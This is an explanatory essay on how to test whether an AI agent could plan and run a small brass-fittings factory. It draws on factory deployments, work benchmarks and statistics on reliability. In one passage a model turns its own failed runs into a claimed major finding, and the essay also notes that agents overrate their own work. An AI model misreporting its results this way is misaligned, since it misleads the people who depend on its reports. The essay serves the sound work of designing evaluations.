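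The Erlangen factory is evidence that AI agents can handle parts of planning and inspection. How strongly it supports integration will depend on how often people reject or rewrite the agents' plans. It is too early to assess dependability. In the simulated production line from Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, every arrangement of agents failed to solve some hidden faults.

### NVIDIA's factory manager

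At a GE Appliances plant in the US state of Georgia, AI cameras look for mistakes such as the wrong gasket on an oven. NPR's *'It can outthink me'* (2026) reports that when a camera spots one, the system stops that part of the line and plays loud music, often AC/DC, which staff know is their signal to come running. People then work out what went wrong.

NVIDIA wants agents to do more of that investigation. Its Factory Operations Blueprint is a template that manufacturers connect to their own data and machines. A central manager agent runs on a language model such as NVIDIA's Nemotron and calls specialized agents. The harness stores the manager's memory, and separate software restricts what the manager can access. Developers decide in advance which decisions need an operator's approval.

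In NVIDIA's example, an ordinary inspection machine flags a circuit board. One agent examines the board again with a vision model, and another sends a robot to take it to the repair station. A third looks for the cause with a model that detects unusual patterns in measurements over time. The system produces a report with its evidence and a recommended correction. NVIDIA used a simulator to demonstrate the agent that sends the robots.

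This covers more of the chain than a camera that stops the line. But the example follows steps that its developers could foresee, and specialized models do much of the visual inspection and measurement. The evidence of integration would be stronger if the manager had checked the purchasing records without being told to and found that the fault began with a new batch of components.

NVIDIA names four Taiwanese manufacturers as the first to deploy such managers, but says three of them are still building their systems. The fourth, Advantech, uses one in its own factories to control heating, ventilation, air conditioning and lighting, and projects a 10% cut in energy use. Building controls are a sensible place to start because a mistake wastes some electricity without ruining a product.

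Foxconn, the largest of the four, projects that its system will cut the time needed to find the cause of a problem by 80%. This helps only if the agent finds the right cause. In tests of quality engineering, agents often ran analyses that their own checks had ruled out.

NVIDIA reports that an inspection system for the computer-parts maker Cooler Master catches 99.6% of defects and has reduced the number missed by 78%. If both figures refer to the same defects, the previous system already caught about 98.2%. NVIDIA doesn't say how many good parts the new system rejects, so the amount of checking left for people is unknown.

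The blueprint therefore offers some support for coverage and a plausible design for integration, but most of the published gains are forecasts. Managers also seem cautious. National Law Review's *Five Steps Every Manufacturer and Supply Chain Manager Should Take* cites a 2026 survey by the consultancy PwC in which only 37% of operations leaders were comfortable letting agents carry out a process from start to finish. The survey measures trust, which may be lower or higher than the agents' abilities justify.

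### Rules for connecting and testing agents

At a conference in Beijing in December 2026, an official said that over 30% of China's larger manufacturers had adopted AI, according to Global Times' *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026). A company with a single AI inspection camera could presumably count as an adopter, so the figure doesn't measure how many let agents make decisions. The conference also included a forum on how industrial agents can work together and how to test their reliability, according to CGTN's *As AI makes decisions for factories, who keeps it in check?* (2026).

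China already has national standards for connecting AI agents. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *China unveils first national standard system for AI agent interconnection*, list seven areas the standards cover, including how agents identify themselves, describe their abilities, find each other and use tools. More than 2,000 agents in important industries have received identity codes. If an agent at the fittings plant ordered the wrong brass, its identity code would help the owner trace the order, but the plant would need a separate check to stop the order before it went out.

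## Demonstrations that would count as evidence

Most figures from working factories come from the companies themselves and leave out how often people had to correct the agents. A test designed to show whether one model could run the fittings plant would be more informative than these figures. How demanding the test must be depends on which version of the claim it is meant to support.

For coverage, a model needs to succeed at a task only once, as long as nobody corrects it along the way. If it turns the drawing into a program that cuts good fittings, it can do that task. Similarly, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model designed three working electronic devices from scratch before its release. This shows that the model can do that kind of design, however many attempts it needed.

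The number of attempts matters more when good results are hard to recognize. A model that succeeds only 5% of the time has a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts. If a simulator can pick out the good program, that may be good enough for the plant. Otherwise an operator would have to test the programs by cutting metal, and a bad one could break the lathe.

Testing integration requires a run of the whole plant. A test of a single task usually gives the model the facts it needs, but in a plant the model has to work out which facts matter. For example, it might have to trace worn tools to its own purchase of cheaper brass. One full run is good evidence of integration if it includes problems like this. A month without such problems is not good evidence, because fixed rules could be enough to run the plant during that time.

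### How many successes are enough

Showing that a model is dependable takes repeated runs, because a few successes can be luck and small error rates add up over many decisions. Suppose the plant needs 20 correct decisions to get from a customer's request to the first delivery, and the model gets each one right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent and any one of them ruins the delivery, the chance of success is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

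Checking the work improves this a lot. Suppose the checks catch 90% of the errors and the agent then tries again once, with the same 95% chance of getting it right. Each step now succeeds with probability

0.95 + 0.05 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.993

The first term covers steps that succeed on the first attempt, and the second covers steps that fail, are caught and succeed on the retry. All 20 steps then succeed about 86% of the time.

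Retries help this much only if the agent doesn't repeat its mistake. An agent that misread the drawing once may well misread it again. If only half of the retries work, the chance of completing the whole chain falls to 57%, and if none do, it falls back to 36%.

A short run of successes is also easy to overinterpret. A system with a true success rate of p has a pⁿ chance of succeeding n times in a row. At a rate of 74%, the chance of ten straight successes is about 5%, so ten successes in ten runs are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as low as 74%.

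| Success rate to establish | Runs needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| At least 74% | 10 |
| At least 90% | 29 |
| At least 95% | 59 |
| At least 99% | 299 |

A single failure raises the number of runs needed to show a 95% success rate from 59 to 93. If each run is a month of production, even 59 runs take almost five years. The owner could count working days instead and finish in three months, but a 95% daily success rate still allows one bad day a month. Days in one plant also aren't independent, since a bad batch of brass can spoil a whole week. Good evidence of dependability would therefore have to come from several plants.

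Tests that repeat each question give a rough idea of a model's consistency. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in a spreadsheet analysis test correctly on all five attempts. Its average on a single attempt must therefore be between 62.5% and 91%. If the average were 91%, its errors would be spread over all the questions, and a retry would fix most of those that someone noticed. If it were 62.5%, the model would always fail the same questions, so retries would be useless, but the factory's owner could identify those questions and give them to a person.

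### What a failure proves

A failed run shows that a model didn't succeed with a particular harness, set of instructions and budget. A better harness may change the result. In Anthropic's tests, a model controlled a robot arm better with a cursor over the camera image, so testing it only without the cursor would have underestimated it.

The same problem affects comparisons between models. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can work out how to solve unfamiliar interactive puzzles. MindStudio, which sells tools for building agents, points out that Astra used an adapter that preserved its reasoning between steps, while OpenAI's chart compared it with models tested under less favourable conditions. Testing Astra with the adapter may fairly reflect how people use it, but the adapter could account for some of the gap between the models.

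If every failure can be blamed on the harness, however, no result can count against the claim. The developers should choose the harness and the budget before the test, and practise on other products. If the model keeps failing with several good harnesses, even when one supplies the information it had been missing, the best explanation is that the model can't do the task.

The developers also shouldn't repair the harness during the test. Suppose the agent doesn't account for the brass already on order, and an engineer adds a list of open orders to its screen. The plant will run better, but the engineer will have noticed and solved the problem, and the test was partly meant to measure whether the agent could do that itself.

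### Tests on freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, 2025), the best-known test of whole jobs, uses projects that clients had already paid people to do. When it was introduced in October 2025, the best agent completed only 2.5% of them well enough.

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) has 240 projects from 358 freelancers, in fields such as architecture, 3D design, video and data analysis. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent gets the client's instructions and files. Three people then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The table shows how the best score has changed.

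| Date | Best system | Projects completed to a professional standard |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Clark (2026) gives the July score as 16.1% in *Import AI 464*, but the organizers now list it as 15.8%. The November score comes from a Dutch news report, Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 was second with 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra third with 20.8%, a difference of about one project. Fable's lead is far too large to be chance, since the random error on its score of 41.3% from 240 projects is about 6 points either way.

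Some of the progress since 2025 is due to better harnesses and bigger budgets. The original agents could spend up to $30 per project. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5 because it costs more to run. The agents also had up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticized each result as a demanding client would. The first agent revised its work until the critic was satisfied or the money ran out. The Center found that this review improved the results, because agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work.

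The critic is useful for finding mistakes, but the organizers couldn't replace the human judges with an AI. They built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched the human verdicts on older models' projects, but it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. For one job, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom in 3D and deliver realistic pictures of it. It made a good-looking picture with an image generator, but the 3D model was crude and had no textures. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and current agents are weak at operating such software. A test of the fittings plant should likewise rely on measurements of the parts, not on the agent's reports or another model's assessment of them.

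The RLI leaves out physical work, direct contact with clients and projects whose results take a long time to judge, so Fable 5.2's score of 41.3% doesn't mean that it could do 41.3% of the plant's office work. According to Welingelichte Kringen, the hardest projects are still those with many files that must be consistent, such as a 3D model of a house that must be right from every side. A factory plan is difficult in the same way because the drawing, machining program, layout and brass order must all describe the same fitting.

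It is also unclear how well results on these projects predict performance over months of work. On the RLI, models do about as well on projects that took people a long time as on short ones. But on OSWorld 2.0, a test of office work on a computer, Clark reports that success fell sharply on longer tasks, and that Claude Opus 4.8, the best model tested, fully completed only 20.6% of the tasks. The difference may be that RLI projects vary so much in kind that their length hardly matters, while OSWorld tasks are chains of steps in which early mistakes carry over. Agents on OSWorld had the most trouble with hidden information, long lists of items, conflicting facts and changing requirements, all of which a production manager deals with every week.

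### Epoch AI's test on its own work

The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own work because it knows exactly what it expects of its staff. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes the first round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Epoch graded the results against the same list of requirements it would use for an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met an average of 65% of the requirements.

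Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the test in November with newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, but none of the six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task.

These averages include partial credit for work that a manager would still send back, whereas the RLI gives none. The RLI's method suits the plant better, because a fitting with 82% of its dimensions right is scrap. But the models look less useful than they are when Epoch's test shows no successes. Epoch had removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually does it acceptably at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that work.

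One failure in the October round resembles the faulty gauge in the tests of quality engineering. GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other models, but it gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a major finding about what the models could do.

Such mistakes are easy to miss in tests that a program can grade. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that these tests favour clear-cut tasks, and that, according to data from inside OpenAI and Google, models handle much shorter tasks in real work than benchmark-based forecasts suggest. OpenAI's GDPval, an earlier test of office work, offers similar evidence. According to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, models did best when the task came with all the necessary information, and worse in occupations where people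 have to build up an understanding over time.

### Five tests for the fittings plant

A test of the plant could start cheaply and become more demanding. The costs in the table are rough estimates for a plant of this size and exclude the cost of running the model.

| Demonstration | Pass mark | Rough cost | Explanation that a pass would rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper plan | Two of three engineers would build from it and consider it as good as a professional's | $13,000 | The model can't plan a plant at all |
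| One batch | At least 495 of 500 fittings pass inspection, with no advice or rescue | $24,000 | The plan only looks right on paper |
| One month's production | 10,000 good fittings on time and at a profit, with four of five planted faults solved | $300,000 | The model can do the tasks but can't connect them |
| Undisclosed second product | Full production within 1.5 times the time a professional team needs | $100,000 | Engineers built the answers for the fitting into the harness |
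| New plant | From an empty building to a monthly profit within a year | $1 million per plant | Success depended on one site, crew or supplier |

For the paper plan, the agent would receive the customer's needs and a budget. It would have to produce the drawing, the process plan, the machining and PLC programs, the layout, a list of equipment with real quotes, and the expected cost per fitting. A consulting engineer would prepare a plan from the same request. Three other engineers would judge both plans without knowing which was which. If the consultant needed 80 hours and each judge 16, the test would cost about $13,000 at $100 an hour.

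The judges should run the programs in a simulator that includes the clamp, though they still won't learn from it whether the bar will vibrate. A machinist might also correct some errors in a plan during the trial run. If the judges find only errors of that kind, going on to the next stage could still be worthwhile.

For the batch, two people who have never used a lathe would spend a week in a rented workshop and follow the agent's instructions. An experienced machinist would stand by to stop the machine if it became dangerous but would give no advice. Two other beginners would get the same week with manuals and the internet instead of the agent. Machine time, wages and brass would cost about $12,000 per pair.

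A batch of 500 is still a small sample. A process that spoils 2% of its fittings would stay within the limit of five bad ones about 7% of the time. The batch is mainly useful for testing whether the instructions work when people follow them using real metal.

For the month of production, the agent would first have to buy the equipment, have it installed and get it running. Two lathes at an assumed $80,000 each make up more than half the cost, though the owner could recover some of that by selling them. The judges would also plant five faults during the month without telling the agent or the operators. They might have the supplier deliver too little brass, swap the wires of two ordinary sensors, lower the air pressure or replace a good gauge with a worn one. For the hardest fault, they could supply a batch of brass that wears out the tools and see whether the agent traces the wear to the delivery.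 None of the faults should involve the safety circuit.

The test should include planted faults, because without them a month of good luck could look the same as a month of good management. Judges can also count how many of the faults the agent resolves. The agent should have to name the cause of each fault and give evidence for it, because it could also get a broken lathe running again by replacing parts until the problem disappeared.

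The choice of second product would stay in a sealed envelope until the first month was over. It might be a steel valve stem that the same lathes can make with different tools, a different program and a new supplier. Once the envelope was open, the engineers could no longer change the harness, but the agent could write new software for itself, because setting up its own tools is part of the job. A professional team would later make the same switch to the second product, so the judges would know how long it should take.

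The idea of a sealed task comes from the AI researcher Andrew Ng's *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026). Ng argues that developers end up tuning their models to published tests, at least indirectly, so a judge should design a task that nobody has seen. For the plant, the greater risk is a harness full of rules about brass fittings, and a sealed product would reveal those rules within days.

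A new plant with other workers and suppliers would test whether the result carries over, but testing enough plants for good statistics would be unaffordable. Three plants would cost about $3 million, and success at all three would still be compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%. Success at all ten of ten plants would raise that figure to 74%. The rest of the evidence would have to come from detailed records of each plant, such as how often the agent came close to missing a delivery.

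### Finding out what the model contributed

A plant might pass every test because it has good software or because it has good workers. Finding out which requires running the plant with parts of the system removed.

One control would run the plant with the software harness but without the model. The plant would keep its reorder formula, control charts, scheduling program and alarms, and fixed rules would make the remaining decisions. In the *MillBill* milling tests, this kind of control showed that the harness accounted for nearly all of the performance. Another control would use similar workers with the same machines and manuals but no AI.

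The two controls measure different things. Suppose the plant makes 10,000 good fittings in a month with the agent, 7,000 with the harness alone and 9,500 with workers who have no AI. The model then adds 3,000 fittings to what the harness can make, but the whole system adds only 500 to what the workers could make by themselves, and the owner might not think that worth the price. If the workers were experienced machinists, the result would also be weak evidence of the agent's knowledge of machining.

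Workers learn during a test, so a crew that works with the agent in March will do better in April whether or not it keeps the agent. The fairest test has two crews, one starting with the agent and the other without it, who then switch.

A third useful comparison is with a skilled manufacturing engineer who has to work the way the agent does, through a computer, a camera and an earpiece. If the engineer also fails, the problem may be that nobody can run the plant well from a distance. Ng's proposal similarly has both the human and the AI system do the job through a computer.

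The judges also need a log of all the help people give. They could sort the entries into the kinds of help people gave in the shop and café trials, and count required signatures as approvals.

| What happened | Kind of help |
|---|---|
| The agent asks for a measurement and the operator reads out 16.03 mm | Hands |
| The owner refuses to pay for $9,000 of brass | Approval |
| An operator mentions, without being asked, that the new brass wears out tools faster | Advice |
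| A machinist stops a howling lathe and resets the tool | Rescue |

An operator is acting as the agent's hands if the agent had the idea, and giving advice if the operator did. An operator who confirms that a cutting tip wobbles when the agent asks is only reporting an observation, but one who suggests checking the tip is giving advice, even though the information is the same. By this rule, the Andon Labs staff who told Luna to look for its attendance policy were giving advice.

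For each entry, the log should also record what the agent was about to do, because the number of entries that changed what happened matters more than the total. The operators will forget to report some of their help, especially small help such as replacing a dull tool early, so reviewers would have to compare the log with video. At least two people should classify the entries independently, since the difference between a question and a hint sometimes depends on tone.

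The model has to stay the same throughout the test. Fable 5.1 completed 17.9% of the RLI projects and Fable 5.2 completed 41.3%, so an update halfway through a month could change the result more than any decision about the plant. But if the test takes a year, its results will apply to a model that few people still use. A practical compromise is to finish each expensive stage with one version and repeat the paper plan and the batch whenever a much better model comes out.

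### Whether success would show generality

A model could run the fittings plant perfectly for ten years without being general. The AI researcher François Chollet distinguishes skill at a task from the ability to learn new skills efficiently. Developers can produce almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in rules, so Chollet considers a high score on a known task poor evidence of intelligence. A better measure is how much experience a system needs before it can do something new.

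Current models have improved at this too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation as saying that Astra used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels. The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, runs the benchmark. According to MindStudio, the ARC Prize team also warned that such a score doesn't prove general intelligence. The puzzles do show that Astra can learn an unfamiliar system by trying things out, as an agent must when a lathe starts to chatter. But a puzzle responds immediately and always in the same way, and failed moves don't waste material.

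Other definitions of generality use human abilities as the standard. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It scores ten abilities, including reasoning, memory and vision, each counting for 10% of the total. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, which is now over a year old, scored 57%. Both scored zero on storing new long-term memories.

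That zero is more informative for a factory than the total score, because one of the skills it covers is applying rules and corrections consistently over time without a reminder. Luna lacked this skill when it forgot its own attendance policy, even though a newer model was running the shop. A system could gain 90% from the other nine abilities and still forget what it had told the factory's operators earlier.

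Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave physical skills and specialized, economically valuable know-how out of their definition of AGI, and they don't offer the score as a forecast of automation. A system might therefore get a perfect score while knowing nothing about holding soft brass in a lathe, or run a factory well and still fail the tests of music or fast reactions.

Ng's definition, the Turing-AGI Test, is closer to real work. A judge designs a job that lasts several days, such as training as a call-centre operator and then taking calls, with feedback along the way. A computer passes if it does the job as well as a skilled person. Because the job includes training, the test measures learning as well as skill. But a few days are too short to show whether the computer would remember a decision from last month, and one job can show only that it can learn that job. A judge would have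 to repeat the test with very different jobs to learn much about how general the computer's abilities are.

One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* applies a looser standard, an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, and concludes that Fable 5.2 almost meets it. Among other things, Fable turned a small USB keyboard into a game console, although there seem to be no public instructions for this. It also planned a business that would tell equipment sales staff about upcoming park and water projects, and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to write the first issues. These results are impressive evidence of breadth, but the business would count as a paper plan in the series of tests for the plant, because the hard part of the request was to earn $20,000 in a year.

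The judges could use the second product in the sealed envelope to measure both skill and learning, by counting how many parts the agent spoils before production is steady. Suppose it spoils 400 fittings on the first product and 380 valve stems on the second, where a professional team would spoil 40. The agent can run a line, but it has learned little from the first product that helps with the second. If it spoils only 50 valve stems, it has learned to set up a machining line, although a plant that moulds plastic or assembles electronics would still be a new test.
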